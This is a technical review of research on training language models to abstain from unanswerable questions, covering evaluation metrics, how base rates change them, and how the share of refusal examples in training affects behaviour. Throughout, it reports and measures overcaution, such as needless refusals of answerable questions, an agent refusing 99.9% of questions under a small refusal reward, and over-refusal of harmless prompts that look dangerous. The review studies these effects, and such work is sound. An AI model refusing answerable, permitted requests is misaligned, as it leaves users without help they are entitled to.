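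A published curve is not enough to predict risk at a new base rate, even if the benchmark's base rate is known. Each point gives only coverage and risk, which depend on three unknown rates: the abstention rate on unanswerable questions, the abstention rate on answerable ones, and the error rate on the answerable questions the system answers. For example, suppose a second system abstains on 71% of unanswerable questions and 19% of answerable ones, and never gets an answerable question wrong when it answers. At a base rate of 50%, it has 55% coverage and 26.4% risk, the same as the example system. At a base rate of 5%, its risk is 1.8%, compared with 11.0% for the example system.

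The right-hand end of the curve would distinguish these two systems, because the risk at full coverage shows how often each one gets answerable questions wrong. But further left, a system may have lowered its risk by withholding answers to unanswerable questions or by withholding wrong answers to answerable ones. The curve looks the same in both cases, and which is more useful depends only on the base rate in the new setting. The area under the curve contains even less information because it reduces the curve to one number.

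These calculations, like the threshold correction, assume label shift. If that assumption fails, a, b and e change as well, and the curve can get worse for reasons that can't be found by reweighting.

### Which measures depend on the base rate

This table compares measures of the example system at the middle threshold, except for the last three rows, which use the curve as a whole. (For those, the thresholds in the previous table are joined by straight lines on a plot of correct against needless abstention.)

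| Measure | π = 50% | π = 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Correct abstention rate | 80% | 80% |
| Needless abstention rate | 10% | 10% |
| Overall accuracy | 80.5% | 81.0% |
| Precision of abstention | 89% | 30% |
| F1 of abstention | 0.84 | 0.43 |
| AUROC of the answerability score | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Risk at 80% coverage | 44.6% | 10.8% |
| AURC | 0.29 | 0.11 |

As before, the two abstention rates stay the same, and so does the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of the answerability score, which is the probability that a randomly chosen unanswerable question is scored as less answerable than a randomly chosen answerable one. F1, the harmonic mean of precision and the correct abstention rate, halves because precision falls sharply. Overall accuracy generally depends on the base rate too, as it did for Hermes3-3B. It barely changes here only because the system handles 81% of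 answerable questions and 80% of unanswerable ones correctly.

Franc, Prusa and Paplham (2023), in *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection*, analysed a formally identical problem. A share π of the images their classifiers receive is unlike anything in the training data and should be rejected. For their experiments, they chose measures that do not depend on π because such images make up more than half of some benchmarks, a share they consider unrealistically high.

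Such measures are good for comparing systems across datasets, but a developer can't choose a threshold with them alone. Franc and colleagues' own rule for the best decision contains π. In the terms used here, the system should abstain when

expected loss on the question if it is answerable + C × [π/(1 − π)] × likelihood ratio

exceeds the cost of a needless abstention, where C is the extra cost of answering an unanswerable question instead of abstaining. The previous section's threshold rule assumed that answers to answerable questions are always right, which makes the first term zero. When the model also makes ordinary mistakes, a change in base rate does more than move the threshold. The evidence of unanswerability gets 19 times as much weight at a base rate of 50% as at 5%, so the best order in which to withhold answers changes as well. A developer who has merged both kinds of doubt into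 one score on balanced data may therefore have a poor ranking for real traffic, and no threshold will repair it.

AUROC also doesn't measure the first term. In an artificial example with known distributions, Franc and colleagues compared several scores while requiring the system to accept at least 70% of normal inputs and at most 20% of abnormal ones. A score that was optimal for telling the two apart had the highest AUROC, 0.88, but the system misclassified 15.7% of the normal inputs it accepted. Using separate scores for abnormality and for likely mistakes reduced this to 13.3%.

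### Criticisms of area summaries

The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) is the most common way to compare methods without choosing a threshold. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) argues that it gives far too much weight to confident errors. This happens because selective risk is divided by the number of answers given, which is tiny at low coverage. If the most confident of 1,000 answers is wrong, the risk starts at 100%, and the error still accounts for 50% at two answers and 33% at three. Summed over all coverage levels, it adds about eleven times as much to the area as an error in 500th place.

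AURC penalizes confident errors most heavily, so it can rank a worse method above a better one. On CIFAR-10, Traub and colleagues found a method that was more accurate than its rival and also ranked its errors better, yet had a worse AURC because of a handful of confident errors out of 446, on images that were ambiguous or wrongly labelled. Datasets of unanswerable questions may well have the same problem, because a system that correctly and confidently answered a SQuAD 2.0 question mislabelled as unanswerable would receive the heaviest penalty. A test set with a higher base rate of unanswerable questions contains more of these mislabelled ones.

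Traub and colleagues propose replacing selective risk with the share of *all* questions that get a wrong answer, which is 14.5% for the example system at a base rate of 50% and 9.6% at 5%. The area under this curve, AUGRC, has a simple formula:

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC_f) × acc × (1 − acc) + ½(1 − acc)²

Here acc is the share of correct answers when the system never abstains, and AUROC_f is the probability that a random correct answer has a higher confidence score than a random wrong one. On five of six datasets, switching from AURC to AUGRC changed which three of the 13 methods ranked highest.

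The new measure is easier to interpret, but it still depends on the base rate. For the example system, it is 0.18 at a 50% base rate and 0.055 at 5%. Even AUROC_f changes, from 0.88 to 0.64, although the AUROC of the answerability score is 0.91 in both cases. At 5%, most wrong answers are ordinary mistakes on answerable questions, and the score is no better than chance at identifying those. Readers of a paper on abstention therefore need to check which two groups its AUROC compares.

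Geifman and colleagues suggest subtracting the area that a perfect score would have, to allow comparison between problems. For the example system, the result is about 0.10 at both base rates, but this is a coincidence. The subtraction does not remove the effect of the base rate, since the result for a score that ranked answers at random would be 0.36 at 50% and 0.13 at 5%.

### Expected cost at a stated base rate

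A developer choosing a threshold needs to know how well each option would serve real users, which neither areas nor per-class rates measure directly. It is simpler to state a base rate, the value of a correct answer (N) and the harm of a wrong one (W), and calculate the result. If abstentions count as zero, a system's value is N times the number of correct answers minus W times the number of wrong ones. The table gives this value per 1,000 questions when a wrong answer does three times as much harm as a correct one does good (N = 1, W = 3).

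| Threshold | π = 50% | π = 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Never abstain | −1,200 | 420 |
| Lenient | −456 | 484 |
| Middle | −30 | 483 |
| Strict | 135 | 392 |

At a base rate of 50%, only the strict threshold is better than refusing every question. At 5%, the strict threshold is the worst of the four, and the lenient and middle thresholds perform almost equally well. The middle threshold at 5% would be worse than never abstaining if a wrong answer did less than about 1.7 times as much harm as a correct answer does good.

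*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses a score of this kind, in which a correct answer earns 1 − τ, a wrong answer loses τ and an abstention earns nothing. The average score equals coverage × (1 − risk − τ), so readers can calculate it from any point on a risk-coverage curve. Answering is worthwhile overall only if the share of given answers that are correct exceeds τ. When W is three times N, τ is 0.75.

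Costs can be hard to estimate, which is the usual objection to this approach and the reason Geifman and El-Yaniv prefer the risk-coverage view. Their example is the cost of disengaging a car's autopilot. But a target risk or coverage also implies a judgment about costs, as does a training share. A developer who is unsure can calculate each threshold's value for several costs and base rates. If the same threshold is best throughout the plausible range, more precise figures are unnecessary.

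### Moving along a curve and getting a better one

A new method may produce fewer wrong answers only because the system abstains more. A stricter threshold raises the rates of both correct and needless abstention, which moves the system along its existing risk-coverage curve. A better curve has lower risk at the same coverage. Heng and Soh (2025) point out in *Know When to Abstain* that achieving this requires improving either the underlying model or the score that selects which answers to give. They show that the best possible score ranks inputs by how much more typical they are of inputs the model answers correctly than of those it answers wrongly. Once a system uses that ranking, changing the threshold can only trade risk for coverage.

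One way to separate the two effects is to compare systems at the same coverage. Fine-tuning a model to abstain typically gives a single risk-coverage point rather than a curve, so *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) adjusts the threshold of a score-based method until it answers the same share of questions as the fine-tuned model, then compares their risks. This is much fairer than comparing raw error rates, but the result holds only for the test set's base rate. The two systems with 55% coverage and 26.4% risk would tie on a balanced benchmark, but one of them would be far better at a 5% base rate.

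Another way is to look at the answers the system would have given if it had not abstained. *I-CALM* (2026) has the model make a forced guess after each abstention, which shows how many of the withheld answers would have been wrong. *Dissociating Answerability from Extraction in LLM Question Answering over Radiology Reports* (2026) looks up the answers that models gave before an example of an unanswerable question was added to the prompt. Adding the example produced 272 new abstentions on answerable questions across 13 models. The withheld answers had averaged 0.70 F1, against 0.75 for those that the models still gave, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. About three quarters of the withheld answers had scored at least 0.5. The example therefore made the models abstain more often without making them noticeably better at choosing which answers to withhold.

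Models can differ greatly in how often they abstain, even when their abstention rates change little with whether a correct answer is available. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) gave eight current models multiple-choice questions on Arctic science, with the option to abstain. When the correct answer was among the choices, abstention ranged from 0% for ChatGPT 5.6 Terra to 63% for ChatGPT Astra. When the researchers replaced the correct answer with a wrong one, abstention rose by only 1.5 to 11.1 percentage points, a statistically significant increase for just two models. Some of the abstentions with the correct answer present may have been sensible, because the model did not know which option was right.

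Abdaljalil and colleagues likewise report that their six models differ mostly by shifts along similar curves, and conclude that the abstention strategy matters more than the choice of model. But their set-up makes this result likely, because all six systems used the same separate model to check the evidence and supply the confidence scores, and so shared most of what determines the curve. On PubMedQA, the areas under their curves still ranged from 0.39 to 0.46.

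## Experiments that vary the share of unanswerable examples

Researchers measure the effect of the training share by training several copies of a model on data with different shares of unanswerable questions, then giving every copy the same test. The most detailed such experiment is by Shi and colleagues, whose reward for refusing was an earlier example. They trained four models at five different shares.

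### Maths problems with something missing

Shi and colleagues started with 40,307 competition maths problems that had known answers. They had o3-mini, an OpenAI model, make problems unanswerable by deleting a necessary condition, making one vague or impossible, asking about something not in the problem, or deleting the question itself. In one example from their instructions, Nadine has 20 white pebbles and half as many red ones, and the altered version says that she has "more than 20" white ones. They also told o3-mini to avoid giveaway words such as "unspecified", and to leave a problem alone if it couldn't reasonably change it. The unanswerable problems therefore look much like the answerable ones, and a model often has to do some of the maths to notice the fault.

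Two of the researchers checked a random sample of 300 problems and found that 87% of o3-mini's changes had worked. They agreed with each other only moderately, which suggests the checking was hard. At an 87% success rate, a nominal training share of 50% is closer to 43.5%. In the other 6.5% of the data, the model may earn a reward for refusing a problem that has an answer.

For each model, the researchers replaced 0%, 1%, 10%, 30% or 50% of the training problems with unanswerable versions and ran 200 steps of reinforcement learning, with 1,024 problems per step. Every problem included an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model did not know the answer. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had been trained to follow instructions beforehand, while Qwen2.5-7B and the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B had not. The researchers tested the models on five sets of ordinary maths problems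 and three sets of unanswerable questions: 246 of the altered problems, 600 maths word problems written by people, and 1,032 factual questions such as "where are all aliens located?"

### Refusal and accuracy at each share

| Model | Unanswerable questions refused, share of 0–1% | Share of 10% | Share of 30–50% | Accuracy on answerable problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | under 20% | 80% | 95% | 55% at 0%, 45% at 50% |
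| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 10–20% | over 80% | over 80% | 50–53% throughout |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 20–25% | 75% | 98% (at 50%) | 36% at 0%, 25% at 50% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 15% | 15% | 90–95% | 49% up to 30%, 43% at 50% |

Most of these figures are approximate readings from learning curves, averaged over the test sets. The first column is probably too high. In the paper's table of final results, Llama refused at most 1% of the questions in each unanswerable set after training without unanswerable problems, not 20–25%. The higher figure may come from earlier in training, because ordinary reinforcement learning made all four models refuse less. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for instance, went from refusing 30% of the unanswerable word problems to 8%. Shi and colleagues call this drop in refusals the "hallucination tax".

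The effect is far from proportional to the training share. For three of the models, most of the change happens between 1% and 10%, and for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B it happens between 10% and 30%. The experiment included no shares within those ranges, so how sharply the change occurs is unknown. Beyond 30%, Qwen2.5-7B refuses no more unanswerable questions than before, and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B refuses about five percentage points more but loses six points of accuracy.

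The effect on answerable problems is harder to interpret. Shi and colleagues report only accuracy, so the 55% of answerable problems that Qwen2.5-7B failed to solve at the highest share could be any mixture of wrong answers and needless refusals. Accuracy may also have fallen because the unanswerable problems replaced answerable ones, so at a share of 50% the model had half as many answerable problems to train on.

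Some of the smaller losses may be noise. At a 10% share of unanswerable examples, the largest drops in accuracy, up to 10 percentage points, are on a competition with only 40 problems. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B lost 10 points there, but it refused almost no unanswerable maths problems at that share, so it is unlikely to have refused many answerable ones. Its accuracy on the other four maths sets changed by at most one point.

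Shi and colleagues also conclude that learning to refuse unanswerable questions transfers from maths to facts, because Qwen2.5-7B refused 94% of the unanswerable factual questions after training with 10% unanswerable examples, up from 1%. But all five answerable test sets are maths. A model that had learned to say "I don't know" to anything that isn't a maths problem would get the same result, and only testing on answerable factual questions could rule this out.

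### How much the reward explains

A rough calculation shows how much of these results the reward explains. Qwen2.5-7B solves about 53% of the answerable test problems when trained without unanswerable ones. By the formula derived earlier, it should refuse when the likelihood ratio exceeds 52 at a training share of 1%, but only 4.8 at a share of 10%. The number of problems above each threshold depends on how well the model can distinguish answerable from unanswerable problems. If we assume the logarithm of the likelihood ratio follows a bell curve of the same width for each kind of problem, a single number determines both curves. We can choose that number to match the 80% of unanswerable problems that the model refused at a share of 10%.

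| Training share | Likelihood ratio needed to refuse | Unanswerable refused, predicted | Unanswerable refused, observed | Answerable refused, predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 52 | 49% | under 20% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 4.8 | 80% (fitted) | 80% | 3% |
| 30% | 1.2 | 91% | 95% | 7% |
| 50% | 0.53 | 95% | 95% | 12% |

The prediction roughly matches the observed plateau. It also implies that when the share of unanswerable examples is 50%, the model needlessly refuses 12% of answerable problems, which would lower accuracy by about six points if it could have solved half of them. Accuracy fell by about ten points, so the smaller number of solvable problems may account for the rest.

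The prediction fails when 1% of the problems are unanswerable. The reward favours refusing about half of the unanswerable problems, but the model refused far fewer. Training probably ended too soon, because each step contained only about ten unanswerable problems, or around 2,000 in the whole run.

Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B departs much further from the behavior predicted from the reward. It solves 49% of the answerable problems, so its thresholds are almost the same as those of Qwen2.5-7B. Yet with a 10% share of unanswerable examples, it refused 1% of the altered problems, while Qwen2.5-7B refused 73%. One possible explanation is that the small model cannot distinguish unanswerable problems from answerable ones, in which case refusing them would not increase its reward.

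Its results at higher shares make this unlikely. A model that couldn't tell unanswerable problems from answerable ones would gain nothing from refusing a typical problem until the share passed about 33%, and above that it would do best to refuse everything. But at a share of 30%, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B refused about 90% of unanswerable questions and kept its accuracy of 49%, so it must have learned to distinguish unanswerable problems from at least those it could solve. The same behaviour would also have earned more reward at 10%, so the model did not learn the best policy at that share.

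The results better fit the other explanation given earlier, that the small model hardly ever wrote "I don't know" and so hardly ever earned the reward for it. A higher share of unanswerable problems helps by giving the model more chances to earn that reward and fewer problems on which a refusal forfeits a possible reward for solving them. At a share of 10%, there are nine answerable problems for every unanswerable one, while at 30% there are just over two. The speed of learning also fits this explanation, since the two instruction-trained models often reached their plateau within 50 steps, while Qwen2.5-7B took 100 to 150.

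*Mem-π* (2026) describes a more direct test. Its model either generates advice from memory for an AI agent or outputs a marker to abstain. When both options were initially about equally likely, the abstention rate settled within roughly 100 training steps. When the marker's initial probability was near zero, abstention rose slowly to about 21% and never reached the other version's level. The model withholds advice from an agent rather than refusing a user's question, but the learning problem is much the same.

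If a model trained with reinforcement learning rarely abstains, raising the share of unanswerable questions is one remedy, but it also pushes the model towards refusing answerable ones. Teaching the model to write refusals before reinforcement learning may work with a smaller share of unanswerable questions.

### Other experiments with reinforcement learning

Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026), in *Abstain-R1*, measured needless refusals, which are missing from Shi and colleagues' results. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on 4,600 worked examples that included refusals, then trained it on the same altered maths problems, with an unanswerable share of about 30%. Their test covers several subjects besides maths.

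| Training | Accuracy on answerable questions | Needless abstention rate | Correct abstention rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 48.8% | 18.8% | 9.4% |
| Without unanswerable questions | 67.5% | 0.5% | 4.4% |
| With them, no fine-tuning first | 53.3% | 12.5% | 65.1% |
| With them, full method | 57.2% | 20.4% | 68.1% |

The model trained with Liang and colleagues' full method is ten points less accurate on answerable questions than the version trained without unanswerable questions, and it refuses one answerable question in five instead of one in 200. Liang and colleagues conclude that their method preserves performance on answerable questions because accuracy rose from 48.8% to 57.2%, but that increase is relative to an untrained model.

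In the third row, the model still reached a correct abstention rate of 65.1% without the worked examples. Before reinforcement learning, it already refused some answerable and some unanswerable questions, and it refused the answerable ones twice as often. So a model apparently does not have to be taught to write refusals first if it already refuses often enough, even when many of those refusals are to the wrong questions.

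Liang and colleagues kept the share of unanswerable problems fixed and varied the penalty for a needless refusal, which in theory has the same effect as changing the share. Suppose that the model solves 60% of the answerable problems. Refusing an answerable problem then lowers the expected reward by 0.6 with no penalty and by 1.6 with a penalty of 1. The likelihood ratio needed to justify refusing rises by a factor of 2.7, just as it would if the share fell from 30% to about 14%. With a penalty of 1, the needless abstention rate fell from 36.2% to 20.4%, and the correct abstention rate fell from 82.4% to 68.1%. A penalty of 0.5 should have given results in between, but its correct abstention rate was lower than either, at 63.9%. Differences of four or five points between such runs may therefore mean little.

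A model's starting point can affect its refusal rate more than the training data does. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) reports on agents that search for information before answering. Fine-tuning on examples with various shares of refusals left the refusal rate at 10–13%. Adding unanswerable questions to reinforcement learning raised the refusal rate to as much as 52.2% in an agent trained from scratch. An agent that had been fine-tuned first kept answering those questions.

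The same researchers also tried a fixed reward for refusing. When they trained an agent from scratch, a reward of just 0.05 led it to refuse 99.9% of the time. This is probably because an agent seldom finds the right answer early in training. If its chance of success is below 5%, a certain 0.05 is worth more than an attempt, and once it stops attempting questions it can't improve.

### Fine-tuning and the order of the data

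Zheng, Shao and colleagues (2026) report the clearest series of experiments outside reinforcement learning in *Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs*. They taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 150 facts about fictional future disasters and trained it to abstain when asked about events and details it had never seen. They used preference training, which gives the model a better and a worse response to each question. Abstaining was the better response for unknown events, while needless abstention was among the worse responses for facts the model was supposed to learn.

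Raising the share of abstention data from 10% to 50% increased abstention by nearly 53 percentage points and lowered accuracy on the new facts by 6.2 points. The published rates suggest that the test had only 70 unanswerable questions, so the increase amounts to 37 questions. The loss of accuracy amounts to 22 questions out of 353. Zheng and colleagues consider this loss modest, and it is smaller than the ten points that Qwen2.5-7B lost. The difference may come from the other half of the mix, which explicitly taught the model not to abstain on facts it knew, whereas Shi and colleagues' reward penalizes a needless refusal no more than a wrong answer.

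In a second experiment, Zheng and colleagues combined their data with a general-purpose preference dataset and changed only the order. The model abstained on 2.9% of the unanswerable questions when they alternated the two datasets at every training step, and on 82.9% when they switched datasets only at saved checkpoints, 100 steps apart. They suspect that alternating at every step dilutes the abstention examples. If so, the share of unanswerable questions within a particular stretch of training may matter more than their share of the whole dataset.

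Training order also had a large effect on a banking assistant, but in the opposite direction. In *FinRAG-12B*, Katerenchuk, Duboue and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer customers' questions from retrieved documents. The model refused 13.2% of test questions when it was trained in two stages, with the refusal examples in the second. When all the data was mixed together, it refused 46.5%, and most of those refusals were needless. It is unclear why mixing increased refusals here but nearly eliminated them for Zheng and colleagues, since the two studies used different training methods, models and tasks.

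Katerenchuk and colleagues also ran the finest sweep of training shares, from 10% to 30% in steps of two points. They found the best balance at 22%, and above 26% the model left many more answerable questions unanswered. However, the 22% figure is ambiguous, so a developer who copied the recipe could end up with any of three quite different mixes. The training set contains 17,795 refusal examples out of 98,648, which is 18% of the total, or 22 refusal examples for every 100 other examples. They make up 46% of the data in the second stage, the only stage that contains them.

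The best share is also hard to interpret without the test set's base rate. The published percentages imply that the mixed model refused 120 of the 258 test questions, 47 of them correctly, so at least 18% of the questions are unanswerable. The staged model correctly refused 19, so it abstained on at most 40% of the unanswerable questions, a low rate for a model whose developers describe its refusals as calibrated.

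An older result suggests that even a small share of unanswerable examples can help. LTU, a model that answers questions about sound recordings, was trained partly on open-ended questions written by GPT-3.5-Turbo. About 6.5% of these could not be answered from the available description of the recording. When LTU was trained without those unanswerable questions, its refusal rate on unanswerable questions fell from 69.3% to 51.9%, while its average score on sound classification hardly changed. It still refused about half of them, which shows that a model can learn considerable caution from other sources and abstain even when the training share is zero.

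### A validation set that favours caution

The training share that appears best can depend on the base rate of unanswerable questions in the test set. In *Extracting Psychological Indicators Using Question Answering*, Pavlović (2023) took RoBERTa, a small language model, already trained on SQuAD 2.0, and fine-tuned it to find passages in Reddit comments that point to a given personality trait, or to report that there are none. The fine-tuning data contained 20%, 33% or 66% unanswerable questions.

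Of the 99,663 validation questions, 73,071 were unanswerable, a base rate of 73%. The table shows the percentage of questions the model got exactly right, with the overall score recalculated for two lower base rates.

| Training share | Answerable | Unanswerable | Overall at 73% (as published) | Overall at 33% | Overall at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 67.9 | 75.8 | 73.7 | 70.5 | 68.2 |
| 33% | 71.5 | 82.8 | **79.8** | **75.2** | **72.0** |
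| 66% | 62.2 | 92.8 | **84.7** | 72.3 | 63.7 |

The most cautious model has the highest published score, by five points. If 5% of the questions were unanswerable, it would score lowest, more than eight points below the model trained on 33% unanswerable examples. It beats that model only if more than about 48% of the questions are unanswerable. Pavlović noticed the problem and preferred the 33% model despite its lower overall score.

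According to the theory, the model trained with 20% unanswerable examples should have abstained least of the three and so done best on answerable questions, but it did worse on them than the model trained with 33%. Pavlović suggests that earlier training on SQuAD 2.0, where 33% of questions are also unanswerable, may be responsible. The difference could equally be due to chance, since each version was trained only once.

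### The parallel with harmful requests

Experiments with safety data, the examples that teach a model to decline dangerous requests, offer only a suggestive comparison, because models may handle such refusals separately from "I don't know". For Llama 2, released in 2023, Meta kept about 900,000 examples of helpful behaviour and gradually increased the safety data to about 100,000 examples, a tenth of the total. Needless refusals became more common as the safety data grew, but on ordinary prompts they stayed near 0.05% even with the full amount. They were far more common on 210 harmless prompts chosen to look dangerous, such as a request for a recipe for a sweet called "Christmas Crack".

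A test of ordinary questions can therefore miss most of the over-refusal that a higher share causes. The same may well be true of training on unanswerable questions, where the needless abstentions would fall on answerable questions that resemble unanswerable ones. If users often ask such questions, a model with a low average rate of needless abstention on an ordinary benchmark may still abstain needlessly much more often in deployment.

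Unlike Shi and colleagues, Meta added refusal examples without removing any helpful ones, and the average helpfulness score stayed constant. This is some evidence that replacing solvable problems contributed to the accuracy losses in the maths experiment. For the later Llama 3 models, Meta adjusted the mix to the size of the model, which fits with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B needing a larger share of unanswerable examples than the 7B and 8B models.

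### Break-even deployment rates

None of these experiments tests its models on a mix of questions with a realistic share of unanswerable ones. But most report results for answerable and unanswerable questions separately, so we can work out the deployment rates at which a given training share would improve overall results. The next table does this for Shi and colleagues' models, comparing training on 10% unanswerable problems with training on none. It averages the final results over the five answerable and three unanswerable test sets, and counts a correct answer and a correct refusal as equally valuable.

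| Model | Accuracy on answerable problems, share of 0% and 10% | Unanswerable questions refused, share of 0% and 10% | Deployment rate above which 10% is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 52.8%, 50.0% | 1.0%, 82.7% | 3.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 53.4%, 49.8% | 6.3%, 91.3% | 4.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 33.8%, 31.8% | 0.3%, 74.7% | 2.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 49.4%, 47.2% | 5.3%, 13.3% | 22% |

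For the three larger models, the 10% mix is better even if only one query in 20 is unanswerable. If an unfounded answer does more harm than a missing one, the break-even rate is even lower. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the 10% mix is a poor choice at almost any deployment rate, because a 30% mix gives far more correct refusals with no apparent loss of accuracy.

Training on a higher share of unanswerable examples is worthwhile only if unanswerable queries are much more common in deployment. With the approximate figures for Qwen2.5-7B, a share of 50% beats a share of 10% only when more than about a quarter of deployment queries are unanswerable. The break-even point for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is similar.

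These rates hold only if users' questions resemble the test questions, and some of them rest on accuracy differences of two or three points, which could be partly noise. Shi and colleagues also tested no training shares between 1% and 10%, the range many developers would most want to know about. For example, if both kinds of error are equally bad and 5% of users' queries are unanswerable, the theory recommends a training share of 5%.

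## Whether refusal training moves the threshold or improves the judgement

A model may refuse too often after fine-tuning because the share of refusals in its training data exceeds the share of unanswerable queries in deployment. On this account, the implied threshold for refusing is too low, and changing the training mix or correcting the threshold will fix the problem. If this base-rate effect were the only cause, two models trained with the same share of refusals would refuse about equally often, whichever questions the developer had paired with "I don't know".

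But some training data may also make a model better or worse at telling answerable questions from unanswerable ones. A change of threshold moves the abstention rates on both kinds of question in the same direction, so a model that starts to abstain more on unanswerable questions and less on answerable ones must have improved its judgement. If both rates rise, the model may only have become more cautious.

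### The same share with different examples

Joren and colleagues compared two training mixes that had the same share of refusals, 20%, but assigned them to different questions. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on 2,000 questions with accompanying text from Musique, and separately on 2,000 from HotPotQA, another dataset whose questions often require combining facts. Both mixes replaced 400 answers with "I don't know". One replaced answers chosen at random, and the other replaced answers to questions whose text a rater model had labelled insufficient. A third mix kept every answer.

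| Fine-tuning data | Musique: correct / abstained / wrong | HotPotQA: correct / abstained / wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.8% / 11.8% / 59.4% | 46.6% / 9.2% / 44.2% |
| No refusals | 31.4% / 0% / 68.6% | 43.4% / 0% / 56.6% |
| 20% refusals, at random | 23.0% / 1.2% / 75.8% | 41.6% / 0.8% / 57.6% |
| 20% refusals, insufficient text | 23.0% / 2.2% / 74.8% | 41.2% / 2.0% / 56.8% |

With either 20% mix, the model abstained far less than before fine-tuning. Relabelling questions with insufficient text instead of random ones added only five or six abstentions per 500 test questions. Random relabelling was likely to fail because the refusals had nothing to do with the questions. The best estimate was therefore a 20% chance of "I don't know" for every question. Some answer will usually be more probable than that, so a model that picks its most probable response will usually answer.

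The targeted mix should have done better, but its labels were inconsistent. The rater judged the text insufficient for about 56% of the HotPotQA questions that Joren and colleagues drew from, or roughly 1,120 of 2,000. Only 400 of these received a refusal, and the other 720 kept their answers. Even if a model could recognise insufficient text perfectly, only 36% of its training examples with such text would have had "I don't know" as the response. How readily a model learns to refuse a question depends on the share of refusals among *similar* questions, which can be far from the overall share.

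This experiment is weak evidence about what a 20% share does in general. Training was unstable, and results varied widely between saved checkpoints. Joren and colleagues kept the checkpoint with the most correct answers. Abstaining earned no credit under that rule, so it favoured checkpoints that answer.

They had more success without retraining the model. They used a simple regression to combine the rater's verdict with the model's own confidence, and the model answered only when the result passed a threshold. Compared with a threshold on confidence alone, this raised the share of given answers that were correct by up to about 10% at the same coverage, though it made no difference for one weak model on Musique. Because the comparison holds coverage fixed, the gains elsewhere reflect a better trade-off between coverage and accuracy.

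### Contradictory labels

Many developers choose refusal examples by testing the model first. In R-Tuning, a method from 2024, they ask the model each training question, keep the original answer if the model gets it right and otherwise substitute "I don't know". When Cheng and colleagues used this kind of labelling, accuracy on TriviaQA fell by more than a third, from 45.05% to 28.57%. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice*, blame such losses on two kinds of contradictory label.

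One problem is what Zhu and colleagues call static conflict. A model may know the capital of one province but not of the next, although its internal representations of the two questions are nearly identical. R-Tuning then labels one question to be answered and the other to be refused. Across models and datasets, Zhu and colleagues found substantial numbers of refusal examples that had a cosine similarity above 0.97 with an answered example.

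Contradictory labels do not have to cause over-refusal. If refusals are a small minority among similar training questions, a well-fitted model will mostly answer. Static conflict makes some questions borderline, and the share of refusals among similar training questions determines whether the model answers or refuses them.

The other cause, dynamic conflict, arises because fine-tuning changes what the model can answer, while the labels still reflect what it knew beforehand. To measure this, Zhu and colleagues briefly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on about 1,000 questions it already answered correctly and confidently, then retested it. On the multiple-choice dataset MMLU, the model initially gave the correct option a probability below 0.5 on 5,175 of 14,042 questions. After training, this probability rose for 69% of those questions, but for only 13% of the others. A rise can be tiny, though,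 and doesn't mean the model now knows the answer. A model that had only become less sure of everything would show a similar pattern, because low probabilities would rise and high ones would fall. On TriviaQA, scores improved for only 12% of the low-scoring questions.

Zhu and colleagues' remedy, CRaFT, discards refusal examples whose scores rose in this trial. It then keeps the remaining refusal examples on which the model was least certain, and the answered examples on which it was most certain. Every refusal-trained version in their comparison was trained on four refusals for each answered question (80% refusals), so any differences between the versions come from the choice of examples.

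| Version | Llama 3 8B, MMLU: correct / wrong / refused | Llama 2 7B, TriviaQA: correct / wrong / refused |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, ordinary prompt | 66.8% / 33.1% / 0.1% | 54.0% / 46.0% / 0% |
| Untrained, told to admit not knowing | 50.0% / 17.0% / 33.0% | 37.0% / 21.7% / 41.3% |
| R-Tuning | 63.9% / 21.6% / 14.5% | 41.3% / 18.3% / 40.4% |
| Selection by certainty only | 57.5% / 15.3% / 27.2% | 45.2% / 20.5% / 34.3% |
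| Selection by change in knowledge only | 62.1% / 18.4% / 19.5% | 38.5% / 15.7% / 45.8% |
| CRaFT (both) | 53.3% / 9.6% / 37.1% | 38.5% / 12.9% / 48.6% |

These results rule out the simplest version of the base-rate account. The refusal rate on MMLU ranged from 14.5% to 37.1% even though the model, test and training share were the same. Even with an 80% training share, R-Tuning did not raise the refusal rate above that of the model without refusal training, which refused 33.0% of the same questions when the prompt told it to admit not knowing.

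They also don't show that CRaFT reduces refusals, although Zhu and colleagues designed it to prevent over-refusal. It refused more than R-Tuning in seven of the eight combinations of model and dataset, and gave fewer correct answers in the same seven. Their case for it rests on a new score, which works out as:

score = share correct − share wrong × (correct ÷ wrong for the untrained model)

For Llama 3 on MMLU, the factor in brackets is about 2, so a wrong answer loses twice as much as a correct one gains. Refusing at random scores zero, and CRaFT's 34.0 is a real improvement on R-Tuning's 20.4 at that penalty. But a model can also raise its score without better judgement, by moving its threshold closer to the best one for the penalty. Compared with R-Tuning, CRaFT gave 10.6 percentage points fewer correct answers and 12.0 points fewer wrong ones. R-Tuning is therefore better for a developer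 who gives a wrong answer half the weight of a correct one.

Other pairs in the table are better evidence of improved judgement. On TriviaQA, CRaFT gave as many correct answers as the version without certainty, and 2.8 points fewer wrong ones. On MMLU, CRaFT refused slightly more than the untrained model with the cautious prompt, yet gave 3.3 points more correct answers and 7.4 points fewer wrong ones. Training on MMLU questions explains part of the MMLU improvement, since fine-tuning without refusals also raised accuracy by 2.7 points.

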